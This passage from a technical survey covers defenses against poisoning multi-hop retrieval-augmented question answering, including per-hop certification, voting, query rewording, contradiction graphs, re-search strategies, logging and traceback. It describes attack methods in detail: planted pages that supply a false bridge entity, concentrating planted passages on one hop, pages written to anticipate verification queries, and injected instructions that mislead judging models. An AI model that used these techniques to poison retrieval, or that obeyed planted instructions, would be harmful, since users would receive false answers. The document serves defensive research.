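3. The system writes its sub-questions before retrieval and passes only the winning entity from hop to hop.
4. The model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

The attacker can't change the query at hop 1, because it comes from the user's question. If that hop has a certificate, the system will find Toll whatever the attacker plants. The query at hop 2 will then be "Where was Mira Toll born?", which is the query that hop's certificate covers. The same argument applies at each later hop, so the final answer is correct if every hop has a certificate. If hop 1 has none, the certificate at hop 2 gives no protection, because it covers Toll's birthplace and the system may be looking up Vey's.

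Let cᵢ be the share of questions with a certificate at hop i, among those with certificates at all earlier hops. The share with a certificate for the whole chain is

C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The table applies this formula to the two certified accuracies above, assuming each holds at every hop. Both accuracies come from single-hop tests and serve only as illustrations.

| Certified at each hop | Two-hop chains | Three-hop chains | Four-hop chains |
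|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 71% | 50% | 36% | 25% |

To certify half of all three-hop chains, a defense would need a certification rate of about 79 percent at each hop. If the evaluator instead measured each hop separately and found that 71 percent of all questions had a certificate at each one, the share of fully certified chains could be anywhere from 13 to 71 percent.

The limit t applies to each hop separately. If the whole collection contains no more than t planted passages, every hop meets the limit. An attacker with more than t can break the guarantee by concentrating them on one hop. Luo and colleagues describe Breadcrumbing, an attack that adds one controlled result to every query. They argue that the number of results an attacker can inject per round matters more than the total. A chain certified for t = 1 would withstand this attack, even though the attacker has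 a passage at every hop.

### The arithmetic of voting

A system can also run several complete reasoning paths and vote on their final answers. Suppose three paths fail independently, each with probability q, and every failure leads to the attacker's answer. The majority is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

Suppose each reasoning path independently fails with probability q, and the final answer is chosen by majority vote. With three paths, the vote fails 21.6 percent of the time when q = 0.3, which is better than a single path, and 64.8 percent of the time when q = 0.6, which is worse. Adding paths strengthens both effects. With five paths, the figures are 16.3 and 68.3 percent.

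Long chains can push q above one half, as in the earlier example of three hops at 30 percent each. Voting on the final answers then increases the error rate. Voting at each hop works better because it corrects an error before the next query depends on it. The table compares the two methods for three-hop questions, assuming independent failures. Both methods use nine readings.

| Risk at each hop | One path wrong | Vote on the final answers of three paths | Vote among three readings at each hop |
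|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 8% |
| 30% | 66% | 73% | 52% |

All these figures assume that the paths fail independently. If all three paths take the founder from the same planted page, they all end at the Senn, and the vote is unanimous and wrong. If q is 0.3 and the paths succeed or fail together on half of the questions, the majority is wrong 25.8 percent of the time, so the vote gives only half the improvement it would with fully independent paths.

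How independent the paths are depends on what the system varies:

| What differs between paths | Errors it can correct | Effect on the page naming Vey |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, with the same passages | Occasional misreadings | Every path still reads it |
| Wording of the query | Pages that one search missed | Some paths may avoid it |
| Passages and source roots | Falsehoods from a single source | Only one path can use it |

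The last option is the safest against one planted page. After each path, the system excludes the pages that path used to identify the founder and any others from the same source root. With one page naming Vey and two independent pages naming Toll, the three paths return Vey, Toll and Toll. The paths can share pages at later hops, but a planted page there would corrupt every path that uses it. ReliableRAG's beam search also keeps several chains, but they can share a triple, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. No form of voting helps much if an attacker misleads every path with true passages.

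Counting final answers also discards the intermediate facts, which show where the paths diverge. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran and colleagues (2023) instead had a model read several chains together and write one answer. They designed the method for ordinary multi-hop questions, not as a defense. A model that reads both Halden chains could notice that they name different founders. But it would also read text derived from the planted page, so that page's influence would no longer be limited. A safer design compares only the names found at each hop and searches again when they differ.

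### Rephrasing the question to reach other pages

A true fact often appears on several pages, and an attacker may not have altered all of them. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) used this redundancy as a defense in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*. In their example, an attacker has altered Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, but a reworded question about his birthplace may lead to his mother's page, which still has the right answer.

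GPT-3 wrote about ten differently worded versions of each original question, and the system retrieved 100 passages for each version. The new versions did not always have the same answer as the original. For example, when the original question asked what year Picasso died, one version asked how old he was when he died. This did little harm because the system used the new versions to search and the original question to find an answer in the results.

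The system then applied a confidence test. It kept its original answer if more than five retrieved passages contained it. Otherwise, it took a majority vote among the answers from the reworded searches that passed the same test.

To simulate attacks, Weller and colleagues replaced the right answer throughout the Wikipedia pages that the original search had found. With 100 poisoned articles, the defense raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 13.8 to 33.2 percent. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy by up to 14 points. It did better than a plain majority vote at every level of poisoning. The tests included only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so they don't measure how the defense affects accuracy when no articles are poisoned. Neither dataset focuses on multi-hop questions.

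Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective for subjects that few pages mention, so it would probably help less with Halden Optics. Their confidence test also counts a name wherever it appears, so genuine pages about Vey could make the claim that he is the founder look well supported. Rewording the query doesn't reliably avoid planted pages either. According to Luo and colleagues, research on an attack called InceptionRAG shows that a search can still reliably retrieve well-designed poisoned documents after a system rewrites the query.

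### ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by answering from each passage separately, but it uses the answers to choose passages. A second model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives that set to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

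On Natural Questions, Shen and colleagues put a prompt injection in the top-ranked of ten passages. With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG raised accuracy under attack from 31.2 to 59.6 percent and lowered clean accuracy only from 66.6 to 66.0 percent. RobustRAG reached 57.6 percent under attack and 60.4 percent on clean data. Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for planted false facts, but none of their datasets is a multi-hop benchmark.

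The tie rule could cause trouble at a hop with little evidence. If one page names Toll and another names Vey, the two sets are the same size and the higher-ranked page wins. A high rank in web search may reflect a site's reputation, but in an ordinary vector index it reflects similarity to the query, which an attacker can raise. An operator without a real measure of source reliability should treat the tie as unresolved and search again.

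Comparing the passages' claims across the whole Halden question would not resolve it either. The founder pages contradict each other, but the pages about Vey's birthplace and the river in Brackwell don't contradict any other page. With one founder page on each side, the largest consistent set contains every other page plus either founder page, so the choice again depends on the ranking. The contradiction graph is therefore more useful within a single hop than across the whole question.

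Shen and colleagues prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, the chance of choosing a planted one falls toward zero as the number of passages grows. The proof also requires the contradiction model to wrongly flag fewer than 6.25 percent of genuine pairs when two of ten passages are planted, and this limit tightens as passages are added. Their model is about 91 percent accurate on a standard test, but that doesn't show that it meets the limit. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of why the method works than as a guarantee for ten passages.

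### PRA-RAG and results on HotpotQA

Tan and colleagues avoid most of the extra model calls by comparing passages as vectors. Their method, PRA-RAG, retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 sets of three. It represents each set as one long vector, then finds the set whose vector lies closest to more than half of the others. The language model receives an average of that set's passage vectors, weighted by each vector's similarity to the question.

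This relies on most sets being free of planted text. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are, which is less than half. Tan and colleagues planted 20 percent of the retrieved passages, which is between one and two passages out of eight, so some of their tests may not have had a clean majority.

The table gives their results for HotpotQA under PoisonedRAG attacks. A model judged whether each answer was correct and whether the attack had influenced it.

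| Model | Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 55% | 23% | 43% |
| Vicuna-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | PRA-RAG | 50% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG blocked the attacker's answer more often than RobustRAG, but with Mistral-7B it gave fewer correct answers. The paper lists PRA-RAG's clean accuracy with that model as 49 percent in one table and 38 percent in another, so it is unclear how much accuracy it loses on clean questions. A version that gives the language model the chosen passages as text, instead of an averaged vector, let 11 to 13 percent of attacks succeed.

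The attacks targeted the final answer and the system searched only once, so these results don't show what happens when a planted intermediate fact, such as a false founder's name, is used in a later search. PRA-RAG's proof also guarantees less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far planted passages can move the vector but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the average limit was about 76 degrees (1.33 radians). Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so this limit still allows a large change in meaning.

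### How many model calls the methods need

Let n be the number of hops, g the number of groups at each hop and m the number of complete paths. The counts below leave out the call that splits the question into sub-questions. The example uses n = 3, g = 10 and m = 3.

| Method | Language model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One path, no isolation | n | 3 |
| PRA-RAG at each hop | n | 3 |
| Several complete paths | mn | 9 |
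| Isolation at each hop, with a vote on names | ng | 30 |
| RobustRAG with keywords at each hop | n(g + 1) | 33 |
| ReliabilityRAG at each hop | n(g + 1) | 33 |
| Ten rewordings at each hop | up to 12n | 36 |
| Several paths, each with keyword isolation | mn(g + 1) | 99 |

ReliabilityRAG also makes g(g − 1)/2 comparisons at each hop with its smaller contradiction model, or 135 in the example.

The delay grows more slowly than the number of calls, because each isolated call reads little text and the calls within a hop can run at the same time. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG was 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG on one graphics processor. Tan and colleagues measured 25.9 seconds per HotpotQA question for RobustRAG and 6.2 seconds for PRA-RAG. Hops must run in sequence, so each one adds its full delay.

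A system can save calls by first discarding passages that don't mention the sub-question's subject under any known name. If only four of the ten passages at hop 1 mention Halden Optics, the vote needs four calls, since the other six would almost certainly have produced "I don't know".

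## Searching again to settle a doubtful hop

When the pages at hop 1 split evenly between Mira Toll and Karl Vey, voting and filtering can only use the pages already retrieved. The system has to search again to find a page that would settle the matter, such as the company's registration record, if one is in the collection. Repeating the same question, "Who founded Halden Optics?", may return more copies of the same claim, because the attacker wrote the planted pages to rank highly for it.

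In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) study how to choose the next query. They built 48 cases in which the initial passages supported a false answer and the decisive evidence was elsewhere in the collection. RobustRAG, voting over the initial passages alone, answered wrongly in all 48. TrustRAG answered wrongly in 24 and abstained in the other 24. Neither method searches again, and the model could not answer from memory because the facts were fictional.

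### Choosing a query that separates the candidates

Socrates-RAG takes these steps:

1. It lists the competing answers and the premises each one needs.
2. It picks one unresolved premise that would separate them and writes a query for it, using distinctive names, reference numbers or sources mentioned in the evidence.
3. It adds the top three results to the evidence. If they settle the premise, the next query can include what they revealed.
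4. After at most two searches, it decides whether the evidence supports a single answer. It then gives that answer with citations or abstains.

A second search is useful only if its results would probably differ depending on which candidate founded the company. For Halden Optics, a good search would be for the company's registration record. If the record names Toll, the next search is for Toll's birthplace. Searching for Vey's birthplace would not help, because he comes from Brackwell whether or not he founded the company. Searching for where Vey was working in the year the company began might also help. If his biography places him at another firm abroad, a page that helped the attacker at hop 2 is now evidence against the planted claim.

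Socrates-RAG searches again when it finds a conflict, whereas backtracking in a graph starts only when a later hop fails. Socrates-RAG can therefore act even though the chain through Vey reaches the Senn without a failed hop.

Before releasing an answer, the system applies a fixed rule to the cited pages and abstains if they fail. The pages must include either an official record that links the subject directly to the answer, or an official record of the bridge fact and the official record it leads to.

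### What the guarantee assumes

Zhao and colleagues prove that their approach always answers correctly, and that repeating the question never does, under four conditions:

- The collection contains records that determine one answer.
- A sequence of at most B premise queries retrieves all of those records among the top r results.
- Repeating or rewording the original question does not retrieve them all within the same budget.
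- The final step answers correctly when it has the records and abstains when it doesn't.

The result follows almost directly from the conditions, and it doesn't promise that a model will think of the right queries. A second formula is more useful in practice. Suppose the final step answers correctly with probability α once it has the decisive records, and abstains otherwise. Two query methods that retrieve those records with probabilities p₁ and p₂ then differ in their share of correct answers by

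α(p₁ − p₂).

An operator can therefore compare query methods by how often they find the decisive records.

Zhao and colleagues also show when the number of planted copies stops mattering. If the registration record outranks every planted copy for the query about registration, adding a thousand such copies can't push it out of the top three. For the original question, three copies that outrank the record are enough to push it out. The argument fails if the attacker anticipates the registration query and writes a page for it.

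### The test against ordinary query expansion

Each of the 48 cases asked where a fictional archive item was stored. The system started with a provisional notice, a verification guide and two planted pages that gave the same false answer. The searchable collection held three more planted copies. In 24 one-hop cases, a signed record stated the true answer. In the other 24, the signed record named the true archive and a storage rule, and the system had to search for that rule to find the answer.

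The comparison method, query expansion, used the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), starting evidence, search tool, budget and release rule. It differed only in asking the model for an ordinary relevant query instead of an unresolved premise. The abstentions and per-question costs below are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Result | Socrates-RAG | Query expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one-hop cases | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
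| Correct, two-hop cases | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Correct, all cases | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |
| Abstentions | 3 | 9 |
| Model calls per question | 3 | 3 |
| Time per question | 25 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Output tokens per question | 2,537 | 1,382 |

Socrates-RAG alone solved eight cases, and query expansion alone solved one. In seven of the eight, Socrates-RAG found the signed record and then searched for the archive or rule that the record named, while query expansion kept using broad terms and retrieved planted copies. A system that searches hop by hop already puts each bridge entity into the next query, so it might gain less from this approach.

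The difference is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .0391). If one of the eight wins had been a tie, p would have been .07. In smaller development tests, the advantage nearly disappeared when the initial documents showed or hinted at what to look for. With record identifiers visible, Socrates-RAG solved 12 of 12 cases and query expansion solved 11. With only the type of source visible, both solved 11.

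The cases came from a template, the search tool matched words instead of meanings, and the planted pages were not designed to defeat Socrates-RAG. The release rule may be the system's weakest point because it identifies official records by their text. An attacker could write a page that looks like a signed company registration naming Vey. A deployed version should instead use a page's recorded source roots to decide whether it is official.

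### Agents that stop at the first direct answer

An agent that can search again may decide it doesn't need to. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 research tasks, each with two sets of business records that implied the same answer without stating it. The attacked version of each task added one page that stated a false answer outright. In one task, certification and delivery records implied that Brindle Components was the only supplier to meet two criteria, but a planted trade review gave Orison Fabrication as the answer.

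Four models solved 82 to 96 percent of the tasks without the false page. Adding it lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 points. In the run examined most closely, GPT-5.4 fell from 81 correct answers to 12, although it retrieved both the false page and at least one genuine record every time. With the false page present, it averaged 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of the needed records in 16 tasks, down from 45. It switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks, and had a complete set in only 10 of them.

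Instructions and easier evidence both helped GPT-5.4:

| Condition, with the false page present | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 12 |
| General instruction to verify | 28 |
| Instruction to check summaries against records, two versions | 64 and 67 |
| One set of records replaced by a page stating the true answer | 63 |
| All records supplied without a search | 91 |

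The more specific instructions described the kind of falsehood used in the test, so they would probably help less against an unknown attack. The result for a direct true page is encouraging for the Halden case, where there may be a genuine page stating that Toll founded the company. But the false pages in *DRNOISE* gave a wrong final answer, and the study did not test a false bridge fact followed by true ones.

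The paper also models why a larger budget may not help. Suppose that disproving the false answer takes m pieces of evidence. Before each search, the agent stops with probability s, and each search finds the next piece with probability p. With an unlimited budget, the chance of disproving the answer before stopping is

((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m.

For m = 3, p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, an agent with no search limit has a 30 percent chance of finding the evidence. A limit of six searches lowers this only to 24 percent. If the system keeps the agent from stopping until it has the evidence or has used all six searches, the chance rises to 66 percent. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that controlling when an agent may stop should come before giving it more searches.

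### When checking does not change the answer

Agents that check a claim may still not act on what they find. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* tested ten agents on 120 shopping queries, using one clean collection and three poisoned ones. The poisoned collections contained the same fake brands and false claims but presented them with increasing persuasiveness. The first only asserted the claims, the second worked them into guides and reviews, and the third added supposed ratings, certifications and reports.

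When a prompt warned agents about poisoning, the share of exposed runs that obtained new evidence from an unplanted source rose from about 2 percent to about 17 percent. That share hardly varied with the type of poisoning. But warned runs recommended a fake brand in 28.6 percent of cases with bare assertions, 36.3 percent with guides and reviews, and 38.6 percent with apparent corroboration. The study calls this pattern the corroboration trap, in which unreliable evidence becomes harder to dismiss as it gains apparent support. The warning also added an average of 1.82 tool calls per query and raised token use by 24.5 percent.

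The fall in the recovery rate from 81.8 to 66.7 percent is much weaker evidence. Agents recovered in 9 of 11 runs with bare assertions, 6 of 9 with guides and reviews, and 2 of 3 with apparent corroboration. These runs are too few to establish that sophisticated poisoning makes recovery less likely, but they do show that agents rarely reached the point where recovery was possible.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, describe a monitoring-control gap, in which a model notices a contradiction but still endorses the planted claim. They told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, then tested it on 50 queries each from Natural Questions and SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. It endorsed the planted claim in 24 percent of queries, compared with 34 percent without the instruction. The 24 percent is a share of all queries, so it doesn't show how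 often the model ignores a contradiction it has noticed. They also report that the model replied "I don't know" to 82 percent of poisoned queries. The 24 and 82 percent add up to more than 100 percent, so some replies may have counted as both.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar gap in longer tasks. Models consistently classified a set of statements as misleading when asked to check them, but research agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports. Verification therefore seems to work better as a separate step that can block a fact than as an added instruction to the model writing the answer.

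Cordon-MAS separates the steps in this way. One model reads the documents and reduces them to short claims. An auditor scores each claim by

risk = influence × (1 − support),

where influence measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a risk above 0.65 and withholds those between 0.45 and 0.65. Another model then decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question, and the model that writes the answer sees only those claims.

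Suppose every founder claim has an influence of 0.9. If one page names Vey and two name Toll, the Vey claim has no support and a risk of 0.9. Each Toll claim has a support of 0.5 and a risk of 0.45, just low enough for approval. If each name appears on only one page, both claims have a risk of 0.9 and the system abstains. Abstaining is reasonable in a tie, but it also means the system rarely approves a fact with a single genuine source.

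Across five datasets, Cordon-MAS endorsed the planted claim in 5 of 241 queries (2.1 percent), compared with 27.5 percent for ordinary retrieval. On HotpotQA it endorsed the planted claim in none of 49 queries, although a later table in the paper lists 6 to 8 percent for the same system and dataset. It answered only 40 percent of clean HotpotQA questions, because it extracts claims from each document separately and misses connections between documents. Applying it to one sub-question at a time might avoid this, but Yu and colleagues did not test that. The auditor also depends on agreement between documents. When several planted pages supported one another, 70.3 percent of their claims passed.

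### Getting the evidence to the model

Once an agent has accepted Vey, it has his name recorded as fact in its notes, and later evidence has to outweigh that record. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied a similar problem without planted passages. They recorded wrong answers that models gave from memory, inserted them into the conversation as earlier answers, and then supplied evidence. Their main test covered four models, 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of question, evidence and wording.

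Nemotron, a small open model, lost 16.1 points of accuracy when the conversation included its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, even though it also had passages containing the right answer. The other three models lost 2 points or less. An operator can avoid the risk by settling a doubtful hop in a fresh call that lists both candidate names without endorsing either.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested whether agents use the pages they find. With the wrong answer still in the conversation, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 points, but the estimated change in accuracy was only 0.5 points (95 percent interval −5 to 6). When they placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs.

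Putting the decisive passage in the model's context worked much better. Compared with unaided search, it raised accuracy by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 (25 questions) and 26.0 points for Nemotron (26 questions). A system that searches again should therefore give the model the relevant text instead of a list of links. But in 19 of 51 runs with the passage in its context, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

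### Abstention as an outcome

Such a run doesn't count as an abstention, which requires the system to say that the evidence is insufficient. Pagadala and colleagues count five outcomes separately: correct answers, repetitions of the earlier error, other wrong answers, abstentions and failures to answer. A defender should do the same, because a fall in attack success could come from an increase in any of the other four.

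Models abstain at such different rates that a system cannot rely on them to decide when to abstain. When given passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer, Gemma abstained in 57.8 percent of responses and Nemotron in 0.6 percent. Gemma also did not abstain consistently. In 160 of 383 cases where it had abstained, it gave the earlier wrong answer once the conversation stated that answer confidently.

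The results for Cordon-MAS show that abstaining can prevent many wrong answers with a small average loss of correct ones. On the three datasets where Yu and colleagues measured both coverage and correctness, Cordon-MAS answered an average of 56 percent of clean questions fully correctly, compared with 60 percent for ordinary retrieval. It gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 12 percent, compared with 40 percent. These averages are calculated from the paper's tables. The loss was much larger on Natural Questions, where fully correct answers fell from 66 to 39 percent of all questions.

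Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a correct one does good, and abstaining does neither harm nor good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For L = 4, the threshold is 80 percent.

Abstention, like the two-source requirement, blocks far fewer clean questions if only doubtful hops can trigger it. An attacker who only wants to block answers can still create doubt by planting a page that contradicts a true fact, so operators should watch for clusters of abstentions about the same subject.

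### When to search again and when to abstain

The system should enforce its stopping rule in code. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely used their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop. Stating the rule in the prompt helped only partly, and stating a search budget led agents to stop at the limit regardless of the evidence.

The rule should depend on what the search has found, because always using the whole budget is wasteful. *HALT* (2026) examined 511 HotpotQA searches that had stopped before finding all the evidence the question needed. Continuing them until they found it raised exact matches from 16.2 to 32.3 percent, compared with 31.1 percent when they used the full budget. These searches were not under attack, though, and a planted page can appear to supply the evidence for a hop, so the rule below also requires an independent source. It combines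 these findings and has not been tested as a whole.

| State of the doubtful hop after a search | Next step |
|---|---|
| Evidence from a new, recognized source root supports one candidate and contradicts or excludes the other | Accept that candidate and rerun all later hops |
| A page states an answer directly but has no recognized root | Treat the answer as a candidate and keep searching |
| The search found a new root but did not settle the conflict | Search for another premise that separates the candidates |
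| The search found only known pages or copies | Try a different type of source once, then abstain |
| The budget is used up and the conflict remains | Abstain |

Two extra searches per doubtful hop is a sensible starting budget, since that is what Zhao and colleagues tested. An operator can adjust it by estimating the value of another search. If the search finds decisive evidence with probability d, and the system then answers correctly with probability α and otherwise gives a wrong answer, the search is worth

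d × (α − (1 − α)L),

measured in correct answers. For d = 0.3, α = 0.95 and L = 4, this is 0.225, so the search is worthwhile if it costs less than about a quarter of what a correct answer is worth. The value of d will usually fall with each attempt, and the operator can estimate it from the logs.

When the system abstains, it can still tell the user what it found. For the Halden question, it could report that the river is the Lode if Mira Toll founded the company and the Senn if Karl Vey did. It could add that it was unable to establish who did.

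## Tracing a wrong answer to the passage that caused it

Some planted facts will pass every check, and the operator may first learn of one when a user reports that the river isn't the Senn. The investigator then has to find the company history that named Karl Vey. That page mentions no river, and the page about the Senn is accurate. Published traceback methods mostly look for text that supports the wrong answer, so on a multi-hop question they can identify an accurate page as the cause. They should work better once the investigator has used a log to find the hop where the chain went wrong.

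### What to log

In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) describe a useful record for a system that searches once. For each run, they log the ranked passages with their identifiers, the passages that reached the model, the full prompt, each passage's position in the prompt, and the output. A multi-hop system needs this record for every hop, along with the fact that links each hop to the next.

| Entry for each hop | Halden example, hop 1 | What it helps the investigator do |
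|---|---|---|
| Sub-question and search query | "Who founded Halden Optics?" | Check that the system split the question correctly |
| Passages returned, with ranks and exact text | Company history first, local history page fourth | Repeat the reading step |
| Passages that reached the model | Both | Rule out pages the model never saw |
| Bridge fact accepted, and candidates rejected | Vey accepted, Toll rejected | Find the first false fact |
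| Model version, prompt and settings | Temperature and random seed | Reproduce the model's choice |
| Version of the collection and index | Snapshot of that day | Repeat the search |

The log should keep the exact text of each passage, or a version number that can be used to retrieve it. An attacker with editing rights could restore the original page after the attack, and an identifier without a version number would then lead to the clean page.

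Before removing anything, the investigator should replay the logged hop unchanged several times, because a model can answer differently on identical input. Suppose the answer is Vey in 70 percent of these replays and Toll in the rest. A single Toll after a page is removed is then weak evidence that the page mattered. If removing the page had no effect, five Tolls in a row would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time.

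### Finding the hop before the passage

With the log in hand, the investigation has four steps.

1. Check the accepted facts against a source outside the collection, starting at hop 1, and stop at the first false one.
2. Take the passages logged at that hop, remove one at a time, and have the model answer the sub-question again. Rank the passages by how much their removal changes the answer.
3. Remove the suspects from the collection, then rerun that hop and every later one with fresh searches.
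4. Search the rest of the collection for other pages that make the same false claim.

In the Halden case, step 1 ends immediately because the company registration shows that Vey did not found the company. An investigator who worked backward from the answer would first confirm that the Senn runs through Brackwell, then that Vey was born there.

Step 1 can also show that there is no planted passage to find. If every accepted fact is true, the sub-questions probably didn't match the user's question, as in the *Top Gun* example. If the founder is wrong but no retrieved passage supports that name, the model probably misread a page or made the name up.

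Cui and Liu warn that removing text can change the retrieval ranking, so an error may disappear even if that text didn't cause it. Step 2 avoids this confusion by keeping the other passages fixed. Step 3 then searches again to show what the next user will get, including any second planted page that moves up to replace the first.

Finding the hop first also saves model calls. With three hops and ten passages per hop, step 2 takes 10 calls and step 3 takes three. Testing every passage in the chain would take 60, because removing a passage means rerunning its hop and every later one (10 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 1).

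### What removing a passage can show

Suppose the investigator skips step 1 and removes pages from anywhere in the Halden chain.

| Page removed | Result of the rerun | Is the page false? |
|---|---|---|
| Page about the river in Brackwell | No answer | No |
| Biography of Vey | No answer | No |
| Planted company history | Toll, then Arnsby, then the Lode | Yes |

Removing any one of the three pages stops the system from answering "the Senn", so a test that checks only whether the wrong answer disappears would also flag the two true pages. Only removing the planted page restores the right answer, and only if the system also retrieved a page about Toll at hop 1. Otherwise, all three removals produce no answer, and only the fact check can distinguish the planted page from the true ones.

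Removing passages one at a time can also mislead within the right hop. Suppose two planted pages both name Vey, and either is enough to make the model use that name. Removing just one changes nothing because the other remains, so the test shows no influence from either page.

The opposite happens when the attack needs both pages. Page A might name Vey, while page B says the records naming Toll are forgeries. If the model accepts Vey only after reading both, removing either page restores Toll, so each page appears fully responsible.

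### Sharing responsibility with Shapley values

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide responsibility by considering every group of suspects. Let v(S) be 1 if the model accepts Vey when it reads the group of suspect pages S along with the unsuspected pages, and 0 if it doesn't. With n suspects, the Shapley value of page i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out page i. This equals the average change that page i makes when the pages are added one by one, over all possible orders.

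If either of two pages can change the answer to Vey on its own, whichever comes first changes it. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. If the attack needs both pages, whichever comes second changes the answer, so each again has a value of ½.

The values divide responsibility sensibly in both cases, but they don't show which case applies. For that, the investigator has to look at the individual reruns:

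| Case | Remove only one page | Keep only one page | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | Vey | Vey | ½ and ½ |
| The attack needs both | Toll | Toll | ½ and ½ |

In the first case, the operator must remove both pages to correct the answer. In the second, removing one is enough, although the other may still be false and could support a later attack.

Single-page tests can miss all three planted pages if any two are enough to cause the wrong answer. Removing one page leaves the other two, so the answer doesn't change, and keeping only one restores the answer Toll. Shapley values do identify the pages, assigning ⅓ to each.

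Exact values soon require a lot of computation. Each rerun in the table repeats one hop with one group of pages, and the original run already gives the result for the full group.

| Method | Reruns for n suspects | 3 suspects | 10 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one page at a time | n | 3 | 10 |
| Also keep one at a time, then remove all | 2n + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
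| Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders | At most 50n | Not needed | At most 500 |

If adding a page never makes the model less likely to accept Vey, 50 random orders are enough to estimate each value with a standard error of at most 0.07. Shortening the list of suspect pages usually takes less work. The investigator can start with pages that mention Vey, Toll or the reliability of the company's records. Searching only for "Vey" could miss a page that discredits the evidence for Toll.

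Shapley values measure how much each page influenced the answer, not whether the page is true. The planted page, Vey's biography and the river page are all necessary for the final answer to be the Senn. If the investigator defines v(S) as 1 when that is the answer, each page has a value of ⅓, so two-thirds of the responsibility falls on the two true pages. If the investigator instead evaluates only hop 1 and defines v(S) by the founder's name, the planted page has a value of 1.

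### RAGForensics: asking a model about each passage

Four published methods automate parts of this work. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts with a question and a reported wrong answer.

1. It retrieves the top five texts for the question.
2. It shows a language model each text separately and asks whether that text tries to induce the reported answer. The instructions tell the model to use no other knowledge and to ignore whether the answer is correct.
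3. It removes every text that the model flags and retrieves again.
4. It stops when the model has cleared five texts.

Repeating the search helps with interchangeable texts because the method judges each text separately and continues past the original top five. If the first five texts are planted and the next five are genuine, the method needs ten model calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three datasets, with five planted texts per question and 50 successful attacks in each test. It missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the genuine ones. HotpotQA was one of the datasets, but the system retrieved texts for the whole question rather than hop by hop.

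RAGForensics did much worse against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it missed 54 to 87 percent of the planted texts (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). The paper attributes these misses to instructions in the texts that mislead the judging model. RAGForensics also does not cover attacks that cause random wrong answers, because the reported answer gives too little information about which texts are responsible.

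### RAGOrigin: combining three signals

*Who Taught the Lie?* presents RAGOrigin, which relies less on a model's judgment of each text.

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and works through it in groups of five. For each group, it has the system answer the question from those texts alone and checks whether the reported error returns. It stops when at least half of the groups tested no longer reproduce the error, and keeps all the texts tested so far.
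2. It gives each text three scores, which measure its similarity to the question, how well a small model predicts the question's words after reading the text, and how probable that model finds the wrong answer after reading both the text and the question.
3. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
4. It splits the texts into two clusters by average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

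Across nine attacks and five datasets, with 100 wrong answers in each test, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3 percent of genuine texts and missed at most 1 percent of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts reduced attack success to 1 percent or less. Each trace took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in calls to an outside model.

The clustering step has a weakness that these figures don't show. It always produces two groups, so it will flag at least one text as planted even if none were. It can also label planted texts as genuine when there are no genuine ones to compare them with. This may explain why a version limited to the top five texts missed 48 percent of the texts planted by a form of PoisonedRAG.

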